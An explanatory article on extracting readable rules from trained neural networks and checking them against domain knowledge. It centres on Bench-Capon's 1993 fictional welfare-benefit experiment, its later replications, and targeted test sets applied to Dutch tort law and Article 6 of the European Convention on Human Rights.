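# Can rules extracted from trained neural networks be verified against domain knowledge?

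## What rule extraction is and what verifying a rule can mean

Rule extraction produces readable rules, trees or automata that describe what a trained neural network does. It starts with a network that already classifies cases well and aims for a description that is short enough to read but still matches the network closely. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and dates the first method to 1988. Many of the papers are from the 1990s. Interest then declined until researchers returned to the interpretability of neural networks. A wider survey, *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024), covers 132 extraction methods for neural networks and other models that people cannot easily read.

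An extracted rule can be checked against the network, to see whether it describes what the network does, or against the subject matter, to see whether it is right about loans, diseases or pensions. A rule can pass either check and fail the other.

### What a network computes, and why people want rules from it

A feedforward network consists of units in layers. The input layer holds the facts of a case as numbers. Each unit in a later layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through an activation function, which in older networks usually squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The result, called the unit's activation, goes to the next layer. Layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. The output unit's activation is the network's answer, and a value above 0.5, for example, might count as "yes".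 During training, a program runs cases with known answers through the network and adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the error, and nobody writes down a rule at any stage.

Inspecting a network's weights after training seldom helps. Craven and Shavlik give three reasons in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* (1997). A typical network of that time already had hundreds or thousands of weights. The effect of one input often depends on the values of others, so a reader can't interpret any input on its own. Hidden units also rarely correspond to anything a specialist would recognise, because a meaningful feature tends to be spread across many units, each of which contributes to many features.

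People want rules for different reasons, which affect what makes a rule good. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, thought that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some ability to explain themselves. The need is greater in law, since a legal decision requires a justification, whereas a correct answer is enough in speech or image recognition, as Bench-Capon (1993) pointed out in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*. Engineers of safety-critical systems have wanted rules to use in validation, and Hailesilassie (2016), in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, lists hazard mitigation and traceability among the uses. Data miners have cared less about the network itself. They hoped that it had found some regularity in the data that nobody had noticed, and that a rule would reveal it.

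### The forms a rule can take

Craven and Shavlik work through a network small enough to solve by hand. It has five yes-or-no inputs, $x_1$ to $x_5$, and a single output unit with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. The unit outputs "yes" when the total of the bias and the weights of the true inputs is above zero. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are true and $x_5$ is false, the total is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, because the two remaining inputs cannot lower it. This gives the **if-then rule** "if $x_1$ and $x_2$ and not $x_5$, then yes." Without "not $x_5$", the rule would be false, because the total could fall to −3. The other two rules are "if $x_1$ and $x_2$ and $x_3$, then yes" and "if $x_1$ and $x_3$ and not $x_5$, then yes." Together, the three rules cover every "yes" among the 32 possible inputs.

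An **M-of-N rule** fires when at least M of N listed conditions are true. The three rules above can be written as one such rule with an added condition: yes if $x_1$ is true and at least two of "$x_2$", "$x_3$" and "not $x_5$" are true. This version is equivalent to the original three rules, and it shows more clearly that $x_1$ is required while the other three conditions can partly substitute for each other.

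A **decision tree** arranges tests in sequence, and each case follows one path through them to an answer. For the same network, a tree could test $x_1$ first. If $x_1$ is false, the answer is "no". If it is true, the tree tests the two-out-of-three condition, and the result is the answer.

**Finite automata** suit networks that read sequences. A recurrent network feeds some of its activations back in as input at the next step, so earlier inputs can affect its current output. An automaton describes such a process with a fixed set of states and a table of moves between them. For instance, an automaton that accepts strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Each 1 switches the state, and each 0 leaves it unchanged.

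Other forms include fuzzy rules ("if income is high and debt is low") and oblique rules, whose conditions are inequalities over weighted sums of inputs. The forms vary because researchers found, as Craven and Shavlik report, that it is often hard to describe concisely what a network has learned without losing precision, and that a form that suits one network can be far too long for another.

### The classification of 1995

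The field still uses the vocabulary introduced in the survey by Andrews and colleagues. The survey sorts methods by the expressive power of their rules (the forms just described), their use of the network's internal structure, their need for a special architecture or training procedure, the quality of their rules, and their computational cost. Use of internal structure and rule quality matter most for verification.

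**Decompositional extraction** uses the network's weights and units. It derives rules for each hidden and output unit separately, then substitutes them into one another until only inputs and outputs remain. The five-input network is an easy case because it has only one unit, so there is nothing to substitute. In networks with hidden layers, the method usually has to treat each hidden unit as either fully on or fully off. If a unit's activation is often near 0.5, its rule is an approximation, and the error carries into every rule that uses it.

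**Pedagogical extraction** uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Craven and Shavlik introduced the best-known example, Trepan, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). Trepan grows a decision tree using labels from the network instead of those in the original records. When a branch has too few training cases to choose the next test, Trepan generates new cases that would reach that branch and has the network classify them. Because it needs only the network's outputs, it works on any classifier. Methods that mix the two approaches are called eclectic.

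Many methods take shortcuts because the search is so large. With $n$ yes-or-no inputs there are $3^n$ possible if-then conditions, because each input can appear as true, appear as false or be absent. Twenty inputs give about 3.5 billion conditions. For a single unit, whose inputs each push it in one known direction, the number drops to $2^n$, or about a million for twenty inputs.

Shortcuts in rule extraction can produce rules that are false of the network they came from. In *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, Duch summarises RULENEG, a pedagogical method from 1994 that takes one case, reverses its inputs one at a time, and keeps as conditions the inputs whose reversal changes the network's answer. If we apply it to the five-input network, starting from the case where $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are true and the other two are false, the total is 5 and only reversing $x_1$ takes it below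 zero. The procedure therefore returns "if $x_1$, then yes", but the network answers "yes" to only 8 of the 16 inputs in which $x_1$ is true. The rule is wrong because any one of the other three conditions can fail without changing the answer, and the procedure never tests two failures at once. If we start from the case where $x_3$ is false as well, it returns one of the three correct rules. A rule *holds of the network* only if it has no exception anywhere in the region of inputs it covers, and a few cases that fit the rule cannot establish that.

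For rule quality the 1995 survey has four criteria, which Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, spells out. **Accuracy** is the share of cases on which the rules give the correct answer. **Fidelity** is the share on which they give the same answer as the network. Write $f_R$ for the rules, $f_N$ for the network and $h$ for the correct answer, and let $x$ be a case from the test set:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \Pr[f_R(x) \neq h(x)]$$

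$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \Pr[f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)]$$

**Consistency** requires that rules extracted after separate training sessions classify the test cases the same way, so two rule sets could have quite different conditions and still count as consistent. **Comprehensibility** is usually measured by counting the rules and the conditions in each. That is a crude proxy, and *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles* cites Freitas's argument that a small number of rules does not necessarily make a rule set easier to understand.

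None of the four compares the rules with what people know about the subject. Accuracy comes closest, but it measures only whether the answers are right on a sample of cases, and a rule can reach the right answers through the wrong conditions.

### Two questions about the same rule

A network's **rationale** is the set of conditions it actually uses to reach its outputs, together with the way it combines them. The rationale is **sound** if it matches the conditions that decide cases in the domain. **Domain knowledge** is what people know about the subject independently of the network, whether or not they have written it down.

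Suppose a lender records whether each applicant's income covers the repayments, whether the applicant is free of unpaid debts, and whether the applicant owns a home. Borrowers repay exactly when their income covers the repayments and they have no unpaid debts, whether or not they own a home. But nearly all the applicants without debts in the lender's past records owned homes, and the network trained on those records wrongly uses home ownership in place of freedom from debt. It approves an applicant exactly when income covers the repayments and the applicant owns a home.

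Four rules that an extraction method might hand to the lender cover all the combinations:

| Extracted rule | Does it describe the network? | Is it right about lending? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse anyone whose income does not cover the repayments | Yes | Yes |
| Approve if income covers the repayments and the applicant owns a home; otherwise refuse | Yes | No |
| Approve if income covers the repayments and the applicant has no unpaid debts; otherwise refuse | No | Yes |
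| Approve every home owner | No | No |

The refusal rule passes both checks because it is true of the network and of lending. But a correct rule may capture only a small part of the network's rationale. This one doesn't show that the network approves the wrong people among those who can afford the loan.

The home-owner rule in the second row describes the network perfectly but is bad lending policy. It is the most useful rule in the table for someone auditing the network, because it exposes the fault. The debt rule in the third row is the dangerous one, because a loan officer will recognise it as sound practice and may well approve a network that turns away tenants with clean records.

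The usual scores give the officer little warning. Say the lender tests the network on 1,000 applicants, of whom 400 cannot cover the repayments and 600 can. Of the 600, 570 are either home owners without debt or people with debt who don't own a home. For the other 30, home ownership and freedom from debt don't match, and the network is wrong about them, so its accuracy is 97%. The home-owner rule scores 100% for fidelity and 97% for accuracy, while the debt rule scores 97% for fidelity and 100% for accuracy. Either pair would look excellent in a published table. If the lender moves to a town where the two facts don't match for 300 of the 600, the network's accuracy drops to 70%, although neither the network nor the principles of lending have changed.

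Which rule is better depends on the purpose. Zhou distinguishes extraction *using* networks, which aims to produce an accurate and readable classifier and treats the network only as a tool, from extraction *for* networks, which aims to understand the network itself. The debt rule serves the first aim and the home-owner rule serves the second. In cases like this, no rule set can score 100% on both fidelity and accuracy.

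The two checks also need different evidence. To find out whether a rule describes the loan network, one can run the network on all eight combinations of the three facts and compare its answers with the rule's. This takes no knowledge of credit. Real networks have far too many possible inputs for that, so in practice people sample cases or look for a mathematical proof, but the evidence still comes from the network alone. Running the network cannot show whether home ownership *ought* to count. For that, the lender needs a credit officer, a written policy, or repayment records for people in whom the two facts do not go together, namely home owners with unpaid debts and tenants without any.

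Records of that last sort are evidence about lending, and nobody needs a theory of credit to read them. But a lender would be unlikely to collect them, or to notice how few the existing files contain, without already suspecting that debt and home ownership might need to be separated. In 1993 Bench-Capon reported networks that were about 99% accurate but ignored two of the six conditions that decided the cases, and concluded that one can judge a network's rationale only with independent knowledge of the domain.

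## The 1993 experiment with a fictional welfare benefit

In the early 1990s some researchers in AI and law hoped that neural networks would spare them much of the work of writing legal rules for computers. The hardest part of that work was dealing with *open texture*, the impossibility of settling in advance how a term such as "dishonest" applies to every new case. Existing programs could handle such a term only after an expert had analysed it, whereas a network seemed to require only decided cases. Critics objected that a network would give answers without reasons. Supporters answered that one could recover the reasons by examining the trained network. Bench-Capon designed his experiment to test this claim.

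### The claims he was answering

One claim came from Rob Walker's 1992 doctoral thesis, which proposed that a network's weights and links could reveal its rationale. Walker belonged to the team behind PROLEXS, a system for advising tenants on Dutch landlord and tenant law. The project began in 1986 at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam (Bench-Capon, 1995, *Book Review*). In early versions, an expert gave each condition in a stored case a weight by hand. The program added up the weights of the conditions present in a new case and compared the total with a threshold. Experts found the weights hard to set, so the team trained a network to find them. According to Aikenhead (1996), in *The Uses and Abuses of Neural Networks in Law*, the team proposed to explain an answer by listing the factors that counted for and against it, or by showing the user the training cases, but neither method proved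 satisfactory.

Laurent Bochereau, Danièle Bourcier and Paul Bourgine extracted actual rules from a network they had trained on sixty years of decisions by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, about the police powers of mayors. Some of the rules matched the written municipal code. Others were new, and in *Modéliser la décision administrative* Bourcier calls them "artificial" rules, meaning regularities in how the judges had decided when the code gave too little guidance. A lawyer could compare the first kind with the code, but the obvious evidence for an artificial rule was the same set of decisions that had produced it.

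Sabrina Sestito and Tharam Dillon had a more general method, BRAINNE, which Dillon, Hossain and colleagues (1998), in *Improvements in supervised BRAINNE*, describe step by step. It trains a network that receives the correct answer as an extra input alongside the ordinary ones. The method then compares the weights that run from each ordinary input $a$ to the hidden units with the weights that run from the correct answer $b$:

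$$\text{SSE}_{ab} = \sum_j (W_{bj} - W_{aj})^2$$

Here $W_{aj}$ is the weight from input $a$ to hidden unit $j$. A small sum means that the input and the answer act on the hidden units similarly, and the method treats this as evidence that they belong together. It multiplies the sum by a measure of irrelevance from another, simpler network. The inputs with the smallest products become the conditions of a single rule of the form "if all of these, then yes". If several different sets of conditions can lead to "yes", one rule is not enough, so the method splits the cases on one input and trains a new network after each split.

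Bench-Capon thought a real area of law would make a poor test of such claims, because if nobody fully understands the area, nobody can say whether the recovered rationale is right. So he invented a welfare benefit, for which he knew the correct rule, and wrote a program to generate claimants, which let him control the kinds of cases the networks were given.

Hunter (1996), in *Commercialising Legal Neural Networks*, later warned developers against using invented cases, since a network trained on them merely learns to imitate the rule that generated them. Aikenhead asked why anyone who already had the rules would not put them straight into a conventional program. These are good reasons not to build a legal adviser this way, but an experimenter has to know the rule to tell whether a network has found it. Aikenhead also objected, more convincingly, to the claim about open texture, because the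 network modelled a whole benefit and not a single vague term. Bench-Capon had already partly conceded this, saying that the benefit looks open-textured only to someone who doesn't know its conditions. He also ran versions with blurred boundaries and got broadly the same results.

### The benefit and the networks

The benefit helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant must meet six conditions:

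1. The claimant is of pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The claimant has paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant's capital does not exceed £3,000.
6. The claimant lives within a certain distance of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, and beyond that distance if the patient is an out-patient. The limit is 50 miles.

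The benefit's conditions differ in kind because legal conditions do. In *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, a later description of the data, Steging, Renooij, Bench-Capon and colleagues rank the conditions by how hard they expected each to be for a network to find. Being a spouse and not being absent are the easiest, since each depends on one yes-or-no fact. Then come capital, which involves a threshold, and contributions, which have to be counted. Age is harder because the threshold differs by sex, so sex matters only for people between 60 and 65. Distance is the hardest because living 10 miles away qualifies the spouse of an in-patient but disqualifies the spouse of an out-patient, so neither distance nor patient type is informative on its own.

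Twelve inputs represent age, sex, the five contribution years, spouse, absence, capital, patient type and distance. Bench-Capon added 52 noise inputs that had no bearing on the benefit, for a total of 64, to test whether they would impair the networks' performance.

The training set held 2,400 claimants, half of them eligible. The program generated the ineligible claimants in six groups of 200, one for each condition. Every claimant in a group failed that group's condition, and the program chose their other facts at random from the full range of values. A claimant generated to fail the age condition might therefore also have too much capital and too few contributions. The same program generated the test cases with a different random seed.

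Bench-Capon trained three networks on these data, with one, two and three hidden layers. The smallest had 12 hidden units, and the largest had hidden layers of 24, 10 and 3 units. On 2,000 test cases, they scored 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% (15, 22 and 25 errors). The noise inputs did little harm to accuracy. Bench-Capon remarked that this performance might be acceptable even in a legal application.

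### Two conditions that made almost no difference

To see how the networks handled age, he built what would now be called a *targeted test set*, in which every claimant meets all the conditions except possibly one, so the right answer depends only on that one. Age ran from 0 to 100 in steps of five for both men and women. A sound network would give an output near 0 below the pensionable age and near 1 from that age on.

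The networks with one and two hidden layers gave an output close to 1 at every age and for both sexes. They would have granted the pensioners' benefit even to young children who met the marriage and contribution conditions. The output of the network with three hidden layers did vary with age and sex, but it accepted people who were far too young, and its qualifying ages for men and women differed by about 15 years instead of the five set by the rule.

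The networks did worse on the distance condition. For all three, the plot for distance and patient type was a flat line near 1, which means they treated the condition as met regardless of either.

Bench-Capon then ran the networks on ineligible claimants who each failed exactly one condition, so the networks could not reach the correct refusal by relying on another failed condition. Accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. The table also gives scores for networks he later trained on claimants of this kind.

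| Hidden layers | First training: ordinary test | First training: single-failure test | Retrained: ordinary test | Retrained: single-failure test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.25% | 72.25% | 99.25% | 97.91% |
| Two | 98.90% | 76.67% | 99.00% | 98.08% |
| Three | 98.75% | 74.33% | did not converge | did not converge |

### How a partial rule reaches 99%

Bench-Capon explained the high scores with a calculation. It starts with 1,200 ineligible claimants, 200 built to fail each condition, and assumes that each has an even chance of passing any condition the program set at random. A network that tests only whether the claimant is a spouse, and assumes the other conditions are met, refuses the 200 built to fail that test. It also refuses half of the other 1,000, who happen not to be spouses either, for a total of 700 correct refusals, or 58.3%. Testing two conditions raises the number of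 correct refusals to 1,000, testing three raises it to 1,125, and testing four raises it to 1,175. A network that tests four conditions therefore wrongly accepts 25 ineligible claimants. Since it also accepts all 1,200 eligible claimants, those are its only errors in 2,400 cases, and it scores about 99%, close to what the real networks achieved.

The even chance was a simplification. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, rebuilt the data and published a range for every input, and with those ranges one can redo the count. Being a spouse and not being absent are still even chances. But capital runs from 0 to 10,000, so a random claimant is under the limit only about 30% of the time. Each of the five contributions is either paid or unpaid, which gives 32 possible records, and only 6 of them contain four or more payments. A network that tests these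 four conditions and ignores age and distance goes wrong only on the 400 claimants built to fail on age or distance, and only when they pass all four tests by luck:

$$400 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{6}{32} \times 0.3 \approx 5.6$$

That is about 6 errors in 2,400 instead of 25, an accuracy of 99.8%. Testing only contributions and capital leaves 45 errors (98.1%), and adding the spouse condition cuts them to 17 (99.3%). On these ranges, then, a network that tested only these three conditions, half of the total, would be slightly more accurate than the best network of 1993.

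Nobody can be sure that the 1993 program used the same ranges, but these ranges fit one other figure better than even chances do. According to Steging and colleagues, ineligible claimants failed an average of 4.1 conditions, whereas even chances throughout would make the average 3.5.

The single-failure scores also suggest that ignoring two conditions doesn't account for all of the networks' errors. If half the test claimants were eligible, as in the training data, a network that applied four conditions perfectly and ignored the other two would be wrong about 400 of 2,400 claimants and score 83%. A network that applied only three conditions would score 75%, and the three networks averaged about 74%. They may have missed a third condition, or they may have applied several conditions too loosely, which would lower their scores in the same way. The plots that Bench-Capon describes show outright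 failures only for age and distance, but the networks probably learned the other four conditions less well than the phrase "ignored two of six" implies.

Training did not correct the fault because the training set had too few examples that exposed it. Given the same ranges, only about nine of the 1,200 ineligible claimants in the set would have failed exactly one condition, including one or two who failed on age and about one on distance. Nearly every claimant who was too young also failed another condition, so a network could reduce its error almost to nothing by relying on the other conditions. The test set had the same make-up, so it was no better at revealing the fault.

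### Retraining on claimants who fail one condition

In a new training set, every ineligible claimant failed one condition and met the other five. The set again had 1,200 eligible and 1,200 ineligible claimants, with the failures spread equally over the six conditions. The network with three hidden layers never got much above 80%. The other two converged, and their accuracy on single-failure cases rose to about 98%.

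Their rationale improved as well. The output now climbed steeply at a particular age instead of staying flat, and the qualifying ages for men and women differed by the correct five years. But women qualified at 45 and men at 50, both 15 years too early. Distance and patient type now affected the output too. The curve for in-patients was almost exact, but the one for out-patients turned at too short a distance, so that at 40 miles both kinds of visitor qualified. Bench-Capon judged the result "much more acceptable, if still imperfect".

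A 15-year error is large for a pension rule, but it barely affects the test scores. If ages are spread evenly, about a quarter of the claimants who fail only on age fall between the learned threshold and the real one, or about 48 claimants in a single-failure test set of 2,400. The two retrained networks made roughly 50 and 46 errors per 2,400 such cases, though some probably had other causes. In the ordinary test set, the same mistake would cause less than one error, because almost everyone between the two thresholds would fail another condition anyway.

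The second training set worked, but Bench-Capon could prepare it only because he knew the six conditions. Someone working from real decisions wouldn't know which of his two training sets their data resembled. He considered an argument that it would resemble the second. People seldom claim a benefit they have no hope of getting, so refused claimants should tend to fail only one or two conditions, and narrowly. He didn't rely on this argument because it assumes that claimants understand the rules.

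### Trying to get rules out of a network

The other question was whether an analyst who did not know the rules could derive them. Bench-Capon tried reversing the network, training it on the same kind of data but with the outcome as the input and the 64 facts as the outputs. Given "eligible", such a network should roughly describe the typical eligible claimant. A fact irrelevant to eligibility should come out near 0.5.

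The clearest results were 0.995 for being a spouse and 0.016 for being absent. The five contributions were between 0.797 and 0.920, capital was 0.118, and age was 0.779. These values are sensible. Each year is paid in five of the six contribution records that qualify, so the expected value for each contribution is about 0.83. If ages run from 0 to 100, eligible claimants have an average age of about 81.

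Two noise inputs came next, at 0.776 and 0.720, followed by sex at 0.354, patient type at 0.409 and distance at 0.56. Bench-Capon counted sex among the factors the method had found, while noting that the noise inputs spoiled the effect somewhat. But if a meaningless input can deviate by 0.28 from the midpoint, a deviation of 0.15 for sex is no evidence that sex mattered. An analyst who didn't know the rules would have had more reason to keep the eighth noise input than to keep sex.

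Distance and patient type come out near 0.5 for a different reason, which better training would not change. Eligible visitors to in-patients live within 50 miles, about 25 on average, while those visiting out-patients live farther away, about 75 miles on average. Across both groups the average is 50 miles, the same as for claimants in general, and patient type also splits evenly. Only the combination of distance and patient type is informative, so any method that scores inputs one at a time cannot detect this.

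This probably also explains why, as Bench-Capon reports, the techniques of Sestito and Dillon "failed to make the illuminating connections". BRAINNE ranks inputs by how closely each is tied to the answer. For rules with alternatives, it splits the cases on the input with the strongest tie. The split should fall on patient type, but patient type by itself has hardly any tie to the answer. Dillon and colleagues later described a related difficulty that arises when several groups of conditions lead to the same answer. Training links all the conditions strongly to that answer, so it is hard to tell which ones belong together.

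Another weakness of the reversed network as evidence about a rationale is that it is a separate network with its own weights, and it learns what eligible people in the data look like. It would give a high value for age even if the network that decides the claims never used age, as was the case for two of the three. A rule built from its outputs might therefore describe the benefit correctly but misdescribe how the network decides claims.

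For the simple conditions, a more direct method is to vary one input and plot the classifier's output. Varying capital alone gives a value close to the £3,000 threshold. For combinations of inputs, an analyst first has to decide which ones to vary together. Bench-Capon found the effect of sex only because he knew that it should alter the effect of age. In the raw weights, sex looked no more important than some of the noise.

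### Whether only domain knowledge can judge a rationale

Bench-Capon inferred from these results that the best-performing network does not have the soundest rationale, and that one can therefore evaluate a rationale only against independent knowledge of the domain.

The premise, as stated, rests on thin evidence. The network with three hidden layers was the least accurate of the first three and the only one that responded to age. But it made only ten more errors than the best network in 2,000 cases, which could be due to chance, and it handled age poorly. The retraining results support the premise much better. The network with one hidden layer scored 99.25% on the ordinary test both before and after retraining, while its score on single-failure cases rose from 72% to 98%. The ordinary test scores therefore could not distinguish the two versions. This one example is enough to show that accuracy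 on cases like the training cases cannot establish that a rationale is sound.

The conclusion would follow if ordinary accuracy and domain knowledge were the only possible evidence, but the experiment itself produced something in between. The fall from 99% to 74% is a change in accuracy, and a person who had never heard of the six conditions could tell from it that something was wrong. Bench-Capon needed the conditions to construct those cases, but a benefit office in another region, where most claimants nearly qualify, might already have such cases on file.

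Whether the experiment supports the conclusion depends on what counts as independent knowledge. If any correctly decided case from outside the training data counts, the conclusion is close to true by definition, because judging a network's soundness means comparing it with the domain, which requires some information about the domain. If independent knowledge means that somebody can already state the conditions, as Bench-Capon usually uses the idea, the experiment does not establish the conclusion, because he did not compare any method that uses only outside cases.

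He is more convincing about what a plot can tell someone who doesn't know the rules. As with the loan network, anyone can find out which inputs the network ignores by running it, and a computer can even test every pair of inputs, since 64 inputs make only 2,016 pairs. But a flat line for age, which would be a serious fault, looks the same as a flat line for the eighth noise input, which would be correct.

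Aikenhead attacked the conclusion from the opposite side, arguing that if analysis of a network reveals a factor no lawyer expected, the lawyers may be mistaken. Some legal scholars hold that the reasons judges give do not fully explain their decisions. On that view, a surprising factor could be a discovery about the law, so whether one treats it as a discovery or a technical fluke depends on one's theory of law. In the fictional benefit, the noise inputs are known to be irrelevant because the experiment was built that way. With real decisions, a reviewer who rejected every unfamiliar factor would be using domain knowledge as Bench-Capon recommends, but might reject a true one. Checking the factor against a fresh sample of cases could help, since a fluke should fade in new data, and this check requires no theory of law.

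Bench-Capon said his counting argument "proves little" because it relies on how failures are distributed in the invented data and perhaps on the kind of network. The experiment does not show how often networks trained on real cases reach high accuracy with a partial rule.

He also saw a use for networks. Someone who already suspects that distance affects in-patients and out-patients differently can plot a curve for each group and use the result to refine the idea, even if the network would never have suggested it. The retrained networks would have supported that suspicion by producing two curves that cross near 40 miles. The original networks, which were equally accurate on the ordinary test, would have produced two flat lines, and the analyst might well have dropped a correct hypothesis.

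## Replications and tests aimed at single conditions

Bench-Capon's findings came from a few trained networks, and two networks trained on the same kind of data can differ by chance. In 2021 Steging and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with current software to test whether they could reproduce the result. They used the same 64 inputs and the same three network depths, and they repeated the data generation, training and testing 50 times. Because 2,400 claimants is a small training set by today's standards, they also ran the experiment with 50,000.

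Bench-Capon had judged the age and distance conditions from plots. The replication also scored the networks on two test sets of 40,000 claimants each. One set varies only age and sex, the other only distance and patient type, and every claimant meets the other five conditions. The table gives the average accuracy of the network with one hidden layer; the deeper networks did about as well. In "single-failure" data, every ineligible claimant fails exactly one condition.

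| Training data | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

The first row nearly matches the 1993 result. Half the claimants in the distance test are eligible, so a network that accepts everybody scores 50%, and these networks scored almost exactly that. Only 42.5% are eligible in the age test, so refusing everybody would score 57.5%, better than the networks' 52%. If the networks accepted everyone of pensionable age, they rejected only about one in six of those who were too young.

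At both sizes, choosing a network by its ordinary test score would mean choosing the one with the less sound rationale. With 2,400 cases, the network with the sounder rationale made nearly four times as many errors on the ordinary test. With 50,000 cases the difference is small, but over 50 runs it is still far too large to be due to chance. These results support Bench-Capon's claim that the best-performing network need not have the soundest rationale much more firmly than the 1993 evidence of ten errors in 2,000 cases.

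Training on the 2,400 single-failure cases produced higher scores on all three special tests than training on 50,000 ordinary ones. The counting argument from the 1993 experiment explains why. With the published input ranges, the 25,000 ineligible claimants in the large ordinary set include only about 190 who fail exactly one condition, and about 22 of those fail on distance. The single-failure set has 1,200 such claimants, with 200 for each condition.

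The networks could learn both conditions. On a simplified benefit with only the age and distance conditions and no noise inputs, networks with two hidden layers scored 99.88% and 98.14% on the targeted tests, even after training on ordinary data. Single-failure training also moved the thresholds to the right places in the full version. The distance curves turned at 50 miles, compared with about 40 in Bench-Capon's, and with 50,000 cases the qualifying ages came out at 60 and 65.

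The two targeted sets leave much of the original fault unexamined, however. In a single-failure test of 2,400 claimants, a score of 72.39% means about 663 errors. At most 400 of them can involve claimants who fail on age or distance. Eligible claimants wrongly refused can add only about 25, because the same networks made no more errors than that on an entire ordinary test. That leaves at least 238 errors, so the networks must have accepted around 30% or more of the 800 claimants who failed on contributions, marriage, absence or capital. Steging and colleagues built no targeted sets for those four conditions because they adopted the two that the 1993 plots had shown to be faulty.

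### Dutch tort law and the balance of answers

The benefit is fictional, so Steging and colleagues also used real law, the articles of the Dutch civil code on when a person must repair damage done to someone else. The act must have caused damage, be unlawful and be *imputable* to the person. If the act broke a statute, the statute must also have been meant to prevent that kind of damage. An act is imputable if at least one of three facts holds: it was the person's fault, the law makes the person answerable for it, or common opinion does.

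Ten yes-or-no facts describe each case, which gives 1,024 possible cases, and 112 of them carry a duty to repair. Networks trained on 5,000 cases saw nearly every combination and scored at or near 100% on every test, but the researchers point out that a lookup table would then be enough. The more interesting networks learned from 500 cases that covered about 35% of the combinations. They scored 98% to 99% on an ordinary test and 91% to 94% on a targeted test of imputability.

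A score of 91% on the imputability test is only slightly better than the 87.5% a network would get without checking imputability. The test combines the eight possible settings of the three facts with the 16 ways of meeting all the other conditions, for a total of 128 cases. The act is not imputable only when all three facts are false, which happens in 16 cases, so a network that ignores imputability is still right in the other 112.

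Steging and colleagues examined those 16 cases separately and found that the network with three hidden layers wrongly imposed a duty to repair in 14 of them (87.5%). It made no mistakes where the act was imputable. Averaging its accuracy on the two groups gives 56%, which is a fairer measure of what it had learned. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, since 14 errors in 128 cases would mean an accuracy of 89%, while the 91.45% reported for this network implies about 11 errors, which would still be most of the 16.

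The cause is the same as in the benefit experiment, although this domain has no noise inputs and no numerical thresholds. Of the 912 combinations without a duty to repair, only 16 fail on imputability alone. A training set with 250 negative cases would include four or five of them. An ordinary test with equal numbers of positive and negative cases would also include few of them, so a network that ignored imputability but got everything else right would score about 99.1%.

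### Turning the test into a method

Steging and colleagues compare targeted test sets to unit tests in software development, where a programmer checks one component at a time on inputs with known answers. They propose the following procedure for any classifier, and in 2023 they made retraining its fourth step:

1. Measure accuracy on ordinary test cases, and go on only if it is high enough for the purpose.
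2. Use expert knowledge to choose the conditions that matter, and build a targeted test set for each.
3. Run the classifier on these sets and compare its outputs with the right answers.
4. If it fails on a condition, retrain it on data in which that condition more often decides the case, and test again.

The most thorough test of the last step used Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij started with a model of Article 6 that legal experts had helped build. Its 32 yes-or-no factors feed into intermediate questions, which feed into five issues. The verdict is "violation" exactly when all five issues are true. The researchers generated 5,000 cases from this model, trained a network on them, and built a targeted test set for each issue.

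Instead of accuracy they reported the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is less easily fooled by an uneven balance of answers. If $TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers and $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of wrong ones, then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

They multiplied it by 100, so 100 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than guessing. The tort network with 14 errors in its 16 negative cases would score 33 on this scale, although its accuracy is 89%. The Article 6 results, averaged over 100 runs, were as follows.

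| Test set | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 99.49 | 99.90 |
| Targeted at issue 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Targeted at issue 2 | 99.80 | 100.0 |
| Targeted at issue 3 | 93.09 | 98.34 |
| Targeted at issue 4 | 99.99 | 100.0 |
| Targeted at issue 5 | 94.94 | 99.08 |

The first issue depends on a single factor, and the second and fourth each require three factors together. The network had little trouble with these but fell short on issues 3 and 5, which have a more complicated structure. For retraining, the researchers generated 5,000 new cases in which every non-violation failed on exactly one issue. Scores on issues 3 and 5 then rose, as did ordinary accuracy. In the benefit experiment, a sounder rationale had lowered ordinary accuracy somewhat, so this result shows that such a loss is not inevitable. The original faults were much milder here, though, so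 the study is better evidence that retraining can improve a good rationale than that it can fix a bad one.

Real legal data are seldom so clean, and the same study spoiled the training data in three ways:

- **Little data.** With training sets of between 10 and 40,000 cases, the network trained on tailored cases did better than the original kind throughout. Its lead was largest for small sets, which are the usual size in legal research.
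- **Inconsistent data.** The researchers reversed a share of the factors and left the verdicts alone. Tailored training kept its advantage on the ordinary test while fewer than about 30% of the factors were wrong, which is about ten errors per case. On the targeted tests it generally stayed ahead up to about 40%. Near 50%, both networks collapsed.
- **Missing data.** The researchers replaced a share of the factors with 0.5, halfway between true and false. The tailored network stayed ahead until every factor was missing.

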